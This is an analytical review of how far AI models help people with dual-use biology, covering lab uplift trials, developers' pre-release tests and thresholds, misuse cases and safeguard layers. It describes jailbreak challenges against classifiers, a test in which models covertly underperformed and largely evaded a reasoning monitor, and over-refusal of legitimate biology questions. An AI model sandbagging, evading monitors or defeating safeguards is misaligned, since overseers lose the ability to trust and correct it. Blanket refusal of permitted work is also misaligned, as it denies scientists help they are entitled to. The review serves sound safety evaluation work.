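There is no sign here of modest gains compounding across the stages of a project, as they did in the earlier four-stage example. The same analysis puts the gain for completing all three core tasks at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, and the raw count of completions was slightly higher in the group without AI.

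The trial was also much less sensitive than its designers had intended. They had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed separately had expected 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

So the result shouldn't reassure anyone worried that AI might double the number of capable people. It is stronger evidence against the forecasters' prediction that more than a quarter of beginners with a chatbot would complete this work in a summer.

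### Larger gains at the computer

The results are much clearer for work that people can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most did one longer task, either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models were from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

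The models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, are 1 to 19 at 5% accuracy and roughly 1 to 5 at 17%. The whole interval is well above 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the gain.

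Novices with AI models beat experts on three of the four tests for which experts' scores were available. On a virology troubleshooting test, for example, novices with models scored 28%, experts 22%, and novices without models 5%. The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they would probably have scored higher with more time, and higher still with the same models.

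People with models did no better on one long virology task, scoring 53% compared with 58% for people without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Everyone had received the key research paper, which suggests that much of the models' value on other tasks came from finding the right source. But this result is hard to interpret because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

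About 90% of the participants with models did not mention that safeguards had made the work difficult. This is worrying, although some of them may have had difficulty without mentioning it.

Trained people also plan biological work better with AI. Anthropic has run trials in which biologists with doctorates plan work in virology, some with a Claude model and some with only the internet. Those who used Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. Biologists who used Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 also did clearly better than those without it, but the assessors didn't consider any of the plans fully workable. Anthropic was testing its own products, and nobody tried to carry out the plans, but the results still suggest that AI can help even experts.

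### Why models can outscore the people using them

In Zhang and colleagues' study, models alone often did better than novices who used them. On one molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, while novices with access to several models scored 25%.

Someone who uses a model has to give it the relevant details and then decide whether to believe the answer. About half of the participants said they were unsure what to think when they compared answers from different models. Those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher, perhaps because others may have rejected correct answers that they didn't know enough to judge.

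One public exam provides weak evidence that people add something to a model's answers. Novices using models scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. But the exam's questions were available online, and the researchers stopped using it early because a few participants had found them.

People may get more out of AI models as they become used to them, and an AI agent that carries out a computer task by itself doesn't depend on the user's skill with models. Experience and agents would both bring novices' results closer to what the models can do alone, even if the models stopped improving.

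However, Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models heavily were no better at growing cells than people who used them lightly. Four in ten never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were useful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

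### Why written and physical results differ

A model can tell someone what healthy cells look like, but the person still has to recognise them under a microscope and handle them without contaminating them. Ouagrham-Gormley's account of tacit knowledge suggests that AI would improve people's performance a lot on written tasks but only a little in the laboratory. The popularity of YouTube fits this view, since a video can show a movement that is hard to describe.

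In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) give another reason: the models often gave wrong advice. Their team from SecureBio and RAND read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, and looked closely at the one task on which the internet group had done slightly better. That task began with choosing materials, which people could do entirely at the computer, where a model ought to be useful.

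According to the reanalysis, the success rate in the hands-on stage was about 41% for the group with models, where the original count implied 21%. The original analysis had counted 56 people in that group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, so the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and some used them. The reanalysis based its rate on the 29 people who used materials and a method that could have worked.

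Those 29 may have been unusually careful, so the others might have done worse even with good advice. Even if all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and succeeded at the same 41% rate, only about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task. That is twice as many as actually did, but two-thirds of the group would still have failed at this task, one of three. Wrong advice explains part of the disappointing result, and lack of skill probably explains a good deal of the rest.

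*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), also written for SecureBio, argues that lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or AI, although people usually learn this from a mentor and the researchers had expected it to be difficult.

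But 71 of the same 76 people failed to complete the three core tasks, in a laboratory that someone else had equipped and stocked. They also didn't have to obtain materials, hide their work or join the separate tasks into one process, as a real attacker would, so the trial probably makes the work look easier than it would be.

### How much the 2025 results say about today's models

When the laboratory trial began, the best models available to participants included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available partway through, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. Since then, OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic has released Opus 5 and Fable 5.

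The result should still apply where it depends on novices' manual skill. A novice in December 2026 is no steadier with laboratory equipment than one in June 2025, unless newer models have become much better at coaching. However, the part of the result that depends on bad advice from models is out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes the team found, and that these models handle badly written questions much better. The team expects that a new trial could find greater uplift.

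The top of the interval for a typical task, 2.62, is a plausible upper limit for mid-2025 models but weak evidence about the limit for current ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst case. Better advice should help people at least a little, but how much is harder to predict, because once the advice is good, the remaining failures are the ones that advice can't fix.

Anthropic has also changed its judgement about how much its models can help trained people. The company now says its tests clearly showed that two of its 2025 models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It says the evidence for its current models is "no longer certain".

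### Five cases from real use

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on how people misused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, includes five cases of research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. According to the company, no AI developer or other private company had published evidence of this kind before.

All five cases involved working scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. Most had links to state institutions or state funding. Three cases concerned viruses and two concerned toxins, and the work in each had a plausible peaceful use, such as understanding a disease or developing a medicine. Anthropic writes of the scientists that it does "not assert that they intended harm". Even the scientists may not know what a programme is for. For example, thousands of researchers in the Soviet weapons programme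 believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

The amount of help varied a great deal:

- In one virus case, Anthropic's classifiers blocked the original requests for help with a funding application. Claude later gave editorial help with the project's research documents.
- In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with two of Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic estimates that the uplift was limited and consisted mainly of clerical help with data analysis and study design.
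- In the last virus case, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan.
- In the two toxin cases, Claude helped with computational design. One of the researchers asked it to keep the descriptions in progress reports deliberately vague. Anthropic gives no estimate of the uplift in either.

Anthropic said the help in such cases ranged from "document curation to true research assistance and acceleration". There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of this the scientists would have achieved without Claude. A virologist can write a grant application unaided, so in that case Claude mostly saved time. The laboratory trial also measured time, but only for beginners. Saving an expert several weeks on each project could matter more than teaching a beginner to grow cells.

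The five cases aren't typical of how scientists use Claude, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones it had found. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company also can't see what people do with downloaded models, so the cases don't show how common such research is.

By Anthropic's account, the two toxin projects continued largely unimpeded until the company banned the accounts. Outside commentary has sometimes made the events Anthropic disclosed sound better controlled than they were. For example, Gounder (2026) writes in the subtitle of *Anthropic report* that the company "voluntarily blocked five concerning chats".

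### The trial that is missing

No published trial has yet tested whether current models help trained people in a laboratory. The thresholds for new weapons concern people with training, as did all five of Anthropic's cases. Trained people might gain more than novices because they can tell good advice from bad and have the manual skill to use it. They might also gain less, because they already know much of what a model would tell them.

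A useful trial would recruit recent biology graduates and experienced researchers, and give them safe but unfamiliar work that usually goes wrong at first. One group would have only the internet, another would also have the best hosted models without their safeguards, and a third would have the best open-weight model. The third group would show how much help people could get even if the safeguards on every hosted model worked perfectly. The trial should measure how long the work takes as well as whether people finish.

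The trial would also need tasks that more people can complete. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in the 2025 trial, researchers need about 280 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. If 30% succeed without AI, they need only about 40 in each group. Trained people should succeed more often than novices, so a trial of trained people could be smaller and still measure AI's effect on them more clearly.

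If developers decide in advance how they will respond to new evidence, as Panjabi suggests, they need to know what size of effect would matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives one reference point, though only from forecasters' opinions about a hypothetical result. They thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the 2025 trial found a fivefold uplift.

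A harder problem is that these trials are slow. The 2025 trial took four people more than a year, and its results appeared six months after the last session, when newer models were available. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as future work. Repeating the same tasks every year would at least show how quickly the effect is changing.

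The money is easier to find. METR (2026), where one of the 2025 trial's senior authors works, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for one leading set of written biology questions, and suggests that AI companies could pool contributions to pay for more trials. The 2025 trial cost about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, two groups of 40 trained people would cost about $1 million, and a third group would add about $500,000. Even if each trained participant cost twice as much, a trial with all three groups would cost about as much as that set of questions.

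## Can tests before release show how dangerous a model is?

Laboratory trials are too slow for most release decisions. Anthropic alone released three versions of its Mythos model between June and November 2026. Developers therefore judge a new model mainly by giving it written questions and computer tasks and asking experts to try it. These tests show convincingly that the best models can solve laboratory problems on paper better than most specialists. They provide much weaker evidence on the harder question developers now face, which is whether a model could replace one of the rare experts that a new weapon would require.

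### From test results to a decision

Developers report their tests in a system card, a document they publish with each new model. The simplest tests are questions with known answers, and developers compare the model's score with scientists' scores on the same questions. In red teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from the model and rate what they receive. Other exercises compare the work of people who use the model with that of specialists. Staff then weigh all the results together.

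A model that refuses to answer can look as if it doesn't know the answer, so developers often test a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 notes that even the helpful-only version occasionally refused or performed poorly on a small fraction of the biology tasks.

### Scores that beat the specialists

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is the best known of the question sets. It has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments, some with images. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would get at most about one question in sixteen right.

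On a virology test that SecureBio published in April 2025, 36 virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Recent models score just under 60%. Anthropic reports 58% for Mythos 5.1 and 59% for Mythos 5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that SecureBio measured 57.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

The newest Claude models score so closely that their order depends on how Anthropic runs the test. Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56% under the old set-up, but under the new one Opus 5 scored 55% and Mythos 5 scored 59%. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful. The test does still distinguish models from virologists.

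The same test is one of four that OpenAI uses for its High threshold. OpenAI compares three of the scores with the 80th percentile of the experts who took the test, and the fourth with the experts' most common answers.

| What the test measures | Experts' mark | Astra's score | Astra's score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
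| Correcting errors in commonly published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, in multiple-choice form | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

In the third row, whether Astra beats the experts' mark depends on how refusals are counted. Astra answered about 38 of the 60 questions correctly and avoided about 16. Its score is below the mark if those 16 count as wrong and above it if they count as right. If OpenAI left them out, the score would be 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the mark. Counting refusals as correct is the cautious choice, but a model can then appear more knowledgeable because its developer has trained it to refuse more often.

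Astra also did worse than the better experts on published procedures but better than them on unpublished ones. One might expect the reverse from a model that learned from published text. This may be partly because different people set the expert scores Astra was compared with on the two tests. Nineteen scientists took the first test and twelve took the second, so two or three people largely determined the expert score on the second.

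OpenAI is considering retiring the last two tests in the table because it thinks they may be close to saturation, the point at which a test is so easy that it no longer distinguishes between good models. Anthropic plans to drop a SecureBio test on evading DNA screening because the scoring can accept designs that wouldn't work and reject some that would.

Tasks for agents may remain useful for longer than written tests. On two of SecureBio's other written tests, Astra scored about the same as or lower than OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. But when SecureBio asked both models to rebuild published biological AI models from the papers describing them, Astra's versions reached 83% of the published performance on average, and Sol's reached 69%.

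The newer Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, which Gary Ackerman and colleagues described in December 2025, is built around the tasks an attacker would face. The researchers collected more than 7,000 candidate questions and kept 1,010, partly by asking whether an answer would give an attacker real uplift. In a pilot, they put the questions to one leading model and had people assess its answers. Because each question belongs to a particular task, the results can show where a model helps most, which a single average score can't do. But the test only measures written answers, and a pilot with one model can't show how well the benchmark separates dangerous models from safe ones.

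### Scores that may be too low

A low score is reassuring only if the test measured the model's full abilities. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or more time could reveal abilities that its tests missed.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 show that a model's results can depend on the resources it is given. In one task, people had two to three hours to analyse and design biological sequences. The model had two hours of computing time and a million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. These tokens cost about $50 at the model's public price, far less than a specialist earns in the same time. When Anthropic gave the model 24 hours, two million tokens and reports of earlier attempts, its results improved on every measure. A well-funded team could afford to give it much more time and many more tokens.

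A model could also do badly on purpose. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on 400 questions from WMDP, the benchmark on hazardous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then told the models to hide what they were doing. A monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly.

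Both models were following instructions, and Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company found no deliberate underperformance. Still, OpenAI's result weakens any safety argument that depends on a low score.

### Anthropic's decisions on the Mythos models

Anthropic releases each of these models in two forms, Fable and Mythos. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Mythos has fewer restrictions, and approved organisations can apply to use it (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)).

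The decision about the non-novel weapons threshold (CB-1) has become routine. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that any model has crossed it, but treats Mythos 5.1 as if it has because it already treats weaker models that way. It treats Opus 5 the same way. Mythos 5.1 scored 81% and 87% on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers scores above 80% notable. Proving that the model has crossed the threshold would change little because the safeguards are already in place.

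The novel weapons threshold (CB-2) is harder to assess. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it placed the model below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The decision therefore depended on whether the model could replace the expert such attackers lack, not just help them.

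The computer tests gave Anthropic little reason to put Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. In the biological sequence task, the model scored above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people for design and above the 90th for prediction. Anthropic considers such results necessary but not sufficient for a model to be dangerous, so it based its decision mostly on the opinions of people who had used the model.

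Experts in biological and chemical defence rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, the score for help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third chemist gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

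The reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 rarely proposed new ideas and tended to return to the same design however they prompted it. It worked from users' assumptions without questioning them, and its plans were too optimistic. It also sometimes misreported earlier research or presented guesses as firm figures. Users with enough expertise caught these errors, but others built on them. These weaknesses are good reasons to doubt that the model could replace a leading specialist, because a team without one would be least able to spot the mistakes.

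In another exercise, biologists with doctorates worked with specialists in language models for 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five teams had an expert in plant disease, and three had a general microbiologist. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one expert team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

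With only five teams, the exercise couldn't show much either way. If expertise made no difference, the two expert teams would still take the first two places one time in ten. All the teams used the model, so nobody knows how the generalists would have done without it. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but people are not always good judges of how much a model has helped them. A plant disease expert with a doctorate also isn't necessarily one of the few world-leading specialists that CB-2 describes.

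Anthropic was also less confident because it ran the expert sessions on an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, which it suspects had worse weaknesses than the released model. Those weaknesses were its main grounds for ruling out CB-2. Anthropic says it saw similar ones in the released model, and it gave Mythos 5.1 the same extra restrictions on dual-use biology that it had introduced for Mythos 5.

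Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a similar exercise with two scenarios, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The participants had 16 hours, or about two working days, so the model may have saved them a lot of time. But no plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated plan came from a team of experts on viruses that infect bacteria.

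Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know how high the estimate of time saved would have had to be to change it. The estimate had nearly doubled, and the passages he quotes don't specify how many days would be too many. He also doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. That concern is reasonable, because each in a series of modest improvements can look too small to justify a new rating.

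### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a High rating in biology in September 2026 because the model passed the experts' mark on three of the four tests in the table when refusals were counted as correct. The company calls the rating a precaution and says further laboratory studies could change its conclusion.

For the Critical threshold, OpenAI used four computer tests in which a model predicts the results of real experiments, such as how small changes to a protein affect its function. The tests are indirect measures of skills that might help someone design a new threat. Astra scored below OpenAI's mark on all four. On the protein test, for example, it scored 0.40, above Sol's 0.30 but below the mark of 0.60.

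Outsiders can follow OpenAI's reasoning more easily than Anthropic's because OpenAI compares test scores with thresholds. But OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and says they are difficult to set. For the three newest tests, it chose them through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

The choice of threshold can determine whether a model passes a test. Anthropic and OpenAI both use versions of a test from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, on the protein shells that deliver gene therapies. Anthropic considers a result notable if the model beats a freely available protein model, and Mythos 5.1 did. On OpenAI's version, Astra scored 0.528, which was below OpenAI's threshold of 0.600 but above the same protein model's score of 0.288. Astra therefore failed, but would have passed under a rule like Anthropic's. The two versions differ too much to compare the companies'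 models.

OpenAI has also had to replace some of its tests for the higher threshold. In one, early versions of the model inferred from the name of a software setting that each question had only one right answer. Another scored answers against a different AI model's predictions, so a model could score well by copying the other model's mistakes.

OpenAI thinks that creative thinking and the design of new pathogens are among the main obstacles to reaching Critical. Its four tests concern design. Anthropic's experts assessed creative thinking directly, and Mythos 5.1's weakness in this area was one of the main reasons they kept it below CB-2. A stronger assessment would include both kinds of evidence.

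### How far scores are from real-world risk

Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, has reviewed the research on these tests. Turner (2026) writes in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, a post about the review, that the review is mostly about what the tests measure and how far this is from an estimate of real-world risk.

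A high test score is far from showing that a model is dangerous, because it doesn't even show whether people can use the model's answers. o3 had scored about twice the virologists' average on SecureBio's test, but in a 2025 laboratory trial, novices with access to it were no more likely to finish the core tasks than novices without it.

Developers can reply that they never meant scores to estimate risk. Question sets are cheap and quick to repeat, and they can give early warning that a model needs closer study. They were also a good way to rule out danger when models failed them, but that use has nearly disappeared now that leading models beat specialists. A further rise from 58% to 65% on the virology test would give a developer very little help in deciding whether to change its safeguards.

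### Judgements that outsiders can't repeat

Anthropic's case for keeping Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 depends heavily on a few people. Anthropic reports ratings from only three chemistry experts, and they ranged from "comparable to a knowledgeable expert" to useless. A different chemist in place of one of the three could have changed the overall impression.

Small panels also make the absence of a top rating less reassuring. If ten experts test a model and none gives it a 4, as many as 26% of all such experts might still give it that rating, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would matter a great deal if a quarter of leading specialists thought a model offered insights as rare as their own.

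Expert judgement is still useful because an experienced scientist can notice that a plan is unworkable for a reason that no automatic test would cover. Several people who tried Mythos 5.1 also independently described the same faults. Anthropic can't publish the conversations, since they might help an attacker. But it could report how many experts took part and what each one decided, and let an independent reviewer read the conversations in private.

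### Developers that grade themselves

Anthropic ran most of its tests of Mythos 5.1 itself. Outside organisations wrote some of the questions, graded some of the answers and helped run the crop exercise, but none of them published its own conclusion on whether the model had crossed CB-2. OpenAI let SecureBio test Astra before release and included a summary of the results in the system card, but OpenAI decided on the rating.

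Anthropic and OpenAI have different incentives to understate a model's abilities. Anthropic had already extended its biology safeguards for the Mythos models, so a CB-2 rating would have changed less than one might expect. OpenAI would have to halt development after a Critical rating in biology. However, it rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, which is evidence that it will accept an unwelcome result, at least in a field where the model's abilities are easier to demonstrate.

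Outside testing of models' ability to do AI research has gone further than outside testing of their biology capabilities. METR (2026) assessed, without pay, how well an early version of Mythos 5.2 could do AI research. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text. A few days earlier, METR had published a separate assessment that used much more of Anthropic's internal information. A biology reviewer would need similar access, and preferably the right to publish without the developer's edits, except those that remove dangerous details.

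Government institutes could do this work. In late 2024, the American and British institutes, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the AI Security Institute, published joint reports on their tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They tested each model on biology, cybersecurity and software development, and compared it with earlier models. In December 2025, the British institute published a report on trends across many models. The best ones exceeded the institute's expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions by up to 60%.

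These publications describe models' abilities but don't establish whether a model has crossed a company's threshold. The British institute's main contribution to Astra's system card concerns whether the model could evade monitoring, and the institute notes that limited time restricted the depth of its analysis. The card's assessment of biological abilities includes no results from either government. Governments may do more testing in private, but the public can't use unpublished results to check a developer's decision.

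### What would make a decision checkable

A developer should first state what result would change its mind. Anthropic does this to some extent for AI research, where one sign that a model has crossed the threshold is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated the acceleration at about 1.9 times, which it could compare with that figure. CB-2 has no equivalent number. Anthropic could set one for its team exercises, such as a feasibility score or a share of graders who prefer the generalists' plans.

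The exercises should also compare generalists who have the model with world-leading specialists and with generalists who don't have it. All of them should work on the same safe problem, and graders should not know who wrote which plan. If specialists and generalists were equally good, four specialist teams competing against four generalist teams would take the first four places only one time in 70. Showing that the two groups were about equally good would require many more teams.

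Developers should publish the size of each expert panel, every rating, and the resources they gave the model. They should also show how scores change with more computing time. If a score is still rising when the test ends, the result is a poor guide to what a well-funded team could achieve.

Waiting for definite proof that a model has crossed CB-2 would leave a long period without clear rules. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic added protections to Mythos and Fable 5 even though it judged them below the threshold. It proposes keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. This would make public the kind of decision Anthropic already makes. For example, a developer could promise to restrict some biological work once generalists using its model matched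 ordinary specialists, well before they matched the best in the world.

Finally, developers need to check whether their test scores predict how much a model helps with physical work. They could have people do the same safe laboratory project with models of different ability, and see whether the models with higher scores help more. If they don't, developers should stop using those scores as evidence about weapons risk.

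## Do safeguards stop misuse without blocking useful biology?

The strictest safeguards on hosted models block nearly all openly dangerous requests, and skilled people have needed many hours to get around them. But these safeguards have also made the models less useful to biologists. For its first two months, Claude Fable 5 diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. In late October 2026, another Claude model still declined nearly two-thirds of a set of questions that specialists thought it should answer for anyone.

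### The layers of protection on a hosted model

Developers combine several safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) explains that these safeguards should fail independently.

The first layer of safeguards is the model's training. Developers show it examples of good refusals and then reward answers that people or other AI systems prefer. The model learns to decline dangerous requests, but it keeps the underlying knowledge. Separate classifiers read requests and answers as they appear and can stop an answer partway through, which is useful when a harmless-looking question leads to a harmful answer.

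| Layer | What it can catch that the others miss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Plainly dangerous requests, wherever the model runs | It changes the model's behaviour and leaves its knowledge in place |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | Dangerous answers that the model was willing to give | They have to work quickly, and they block harmless requests too |
| Later review of traffic | Suspicious patterns across many conversations, and flaws that people are already using | The user already has the answers |
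| Account checks and bans | Users whose identity or past behaviour is the warning sign | Knowing who someone is doesn't reveal what they intend |
| Rewards for reported flaws | Weaknesses that the company's own testers didn't think of | A person who finds a flaw may prefer to keep it |
| Protection of the weights | Thieves who would run the model without any of the other layers | Insiders and well-funded states are hard to stop |

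Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how these layers worked when the company first switched them on. When Anthropic reviews traffic later, it can use slower, more powerful classifiers because nobody is waiting for a reply. The company offered between $1,500 and $26,000 to anyone who reported a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. It also paid outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for such methods and for leaked account credentials. The company expected to fix many flaws within one to ten days, and more fundamental ones within weeks or months.

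Companies don't all use the same safeguards. In July 2025, the safety frameworks of all Frontier Model Forum members included trained refusals and automated monitoring, but only some included custom-built classifiers. The Forum still classed checks on users' identities as experimental. Just over a year later, both Anthropic and OpenAI had programmes based on such checks.

### How hard the safeguards are to defeat

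Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, methods that get past safeguards on many different questions, because it expected a beginner to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Even a classifier that missed half of all dangerous requests would let thirty in a row through only about once in a billion tries if its misses were independent. But they are not independent, because a method that works on one question may work on the next. A universal jailbreak would therefore remove most of the protection at once.

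Two tests of early classifiers, described in the same report, give some idea of how hard it is to find one. In the first, Anthropic invited 405 people, who spent more than 3,000 hours in total. Nobody found a method that drew out answers as detailed as an unguarded model's on most of the questions. The second was a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight. Those four each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average.

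The answers people obtained in the challenge were also usually less detailed than an unguarded model's. When Anthropic scored both for detail, successful attempts averaged about 70% of the unguarded model's score across the eight questions, though they scored slightly higher on one. The average probably overstates how much detail was lost, because people moved on as soon as an answer passed.

These results are good evidence that the safeguards prevent casual misuse. Fifty hours is a lot of work for someone acting on impulse but very little for a funded team, and once one person publishes a working method, others can use it without repeating that work. Anthropic therefore also needs to watch for published methods and fix flaws quickly. 339 people got past the first question, so the classifiers were much weaker against someone who needed only one answer. The company acknowledges that its protection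 is lower when a small amount of guidance would be enough, but considers such threats less likely.

The tests also didn't cover the classifiers that Anthropic deployed. Those were smaller and meant to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to defeat. Anthropic also tested versions close to release, and says that its testers and outside partners found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, all of which it could fix.

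More recent public evidence is thin. In July 2026, CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had said it had not yet seen a jailbreak that affected Fable 5's restrictions on biology or cybersecurity. That is mildly reassuring, since many people had tried. But Anthropic was responding to a case where outside researchers got Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards should have blocked. The company called the case "borderline", so whether a safeguard has failed can depend on how the company defines failure.

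### Why most blocked requests are harmless

A classifier can miss a dangerous request or block a harmless one (a false positive). Developers can usually reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other.

Suppose a company receives ten million biology requests in a month, 100 of them dangerous, and its classifier is right 99% of the time about both dangerous and harmless requests. These numbers are invented, and the real share of dangerous requests is unknown. The classifier would block 99 of the dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless ones, or about 100,000. Roughly one in a thousand blocked requests would be dangerous.

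In general, if *d* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous requests that the classifier blocks, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it blocks, then the dangerous share of all blocked requests is

*ds* / (*ds* + (1 − *d*)*f*).

When *d* is tiny, most blocks are correct only if *f* is tiny too. In this example, at least half of the company's blocks would be correct only if it blocked no more than about one in 100,000 harmless requests.

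The next table gives the same company three settings to choose from, again with invented numbers.

| Setting | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed | Dangerous share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1,000,000 (10%) | 99 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Middle | 150,000 (1.5%) | 98 | 2 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Narrow | 10,000 (0.1%) | 90 | 10 | 1 in 112 |

Switching from the broad setting to the middle one avoids blocking 850,000 harmless requests a month but lets through one more dangerous one. If each needless block wastes two minutes, users lose an extra 28,000 hours a month under the broad setting to stop that one request. This could be worthwhile if the request might contribute to a disaster. But a single answer is rarely enough to cause one, so the company also needs to know whether a dangerous user could get through repeatedly.

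The arithmetic affects how a company should treat users after a block. One block is very weak evidence that a user means harm, and Anthropic tells users that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation" of its rules. Several blocks are weaker evidence than they seem, because the classifier's mistakes aren't independent. If they were, and one user in 100,000 were dangerous, three blocks in a row from the 99% classifier would put the odds that the user was dangerous at nearly ten to one. But a vaccine researcher may set off the classifier every day, because the job involves the words and methods it screens for. Human reviewers who see only a list of repeated blocks would therefore find many vaccine researchers.

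The Frontier Model Forum's list includes an experimental safeguard that warrants caution, which is to slow down or worsen a suspicious user's answers without telling them. If dangerous users are rare, most of the people who received these answers would be honest. An open refusal would send an honest scientist elsewhere, but secretly bad advice could ruin months of their work.

### Claude Fable 5 and its biology classifier

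When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The system passed blocked queries to a weaker model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch (HLTH, 2026) and Opus 5 by August.

Anthropic's reason was that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and might significantly help an attacker. It also thought harmful work was hard to distinguish from useful work. Its examples include live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and a blood-pressure medicine that came from research on snake venom.

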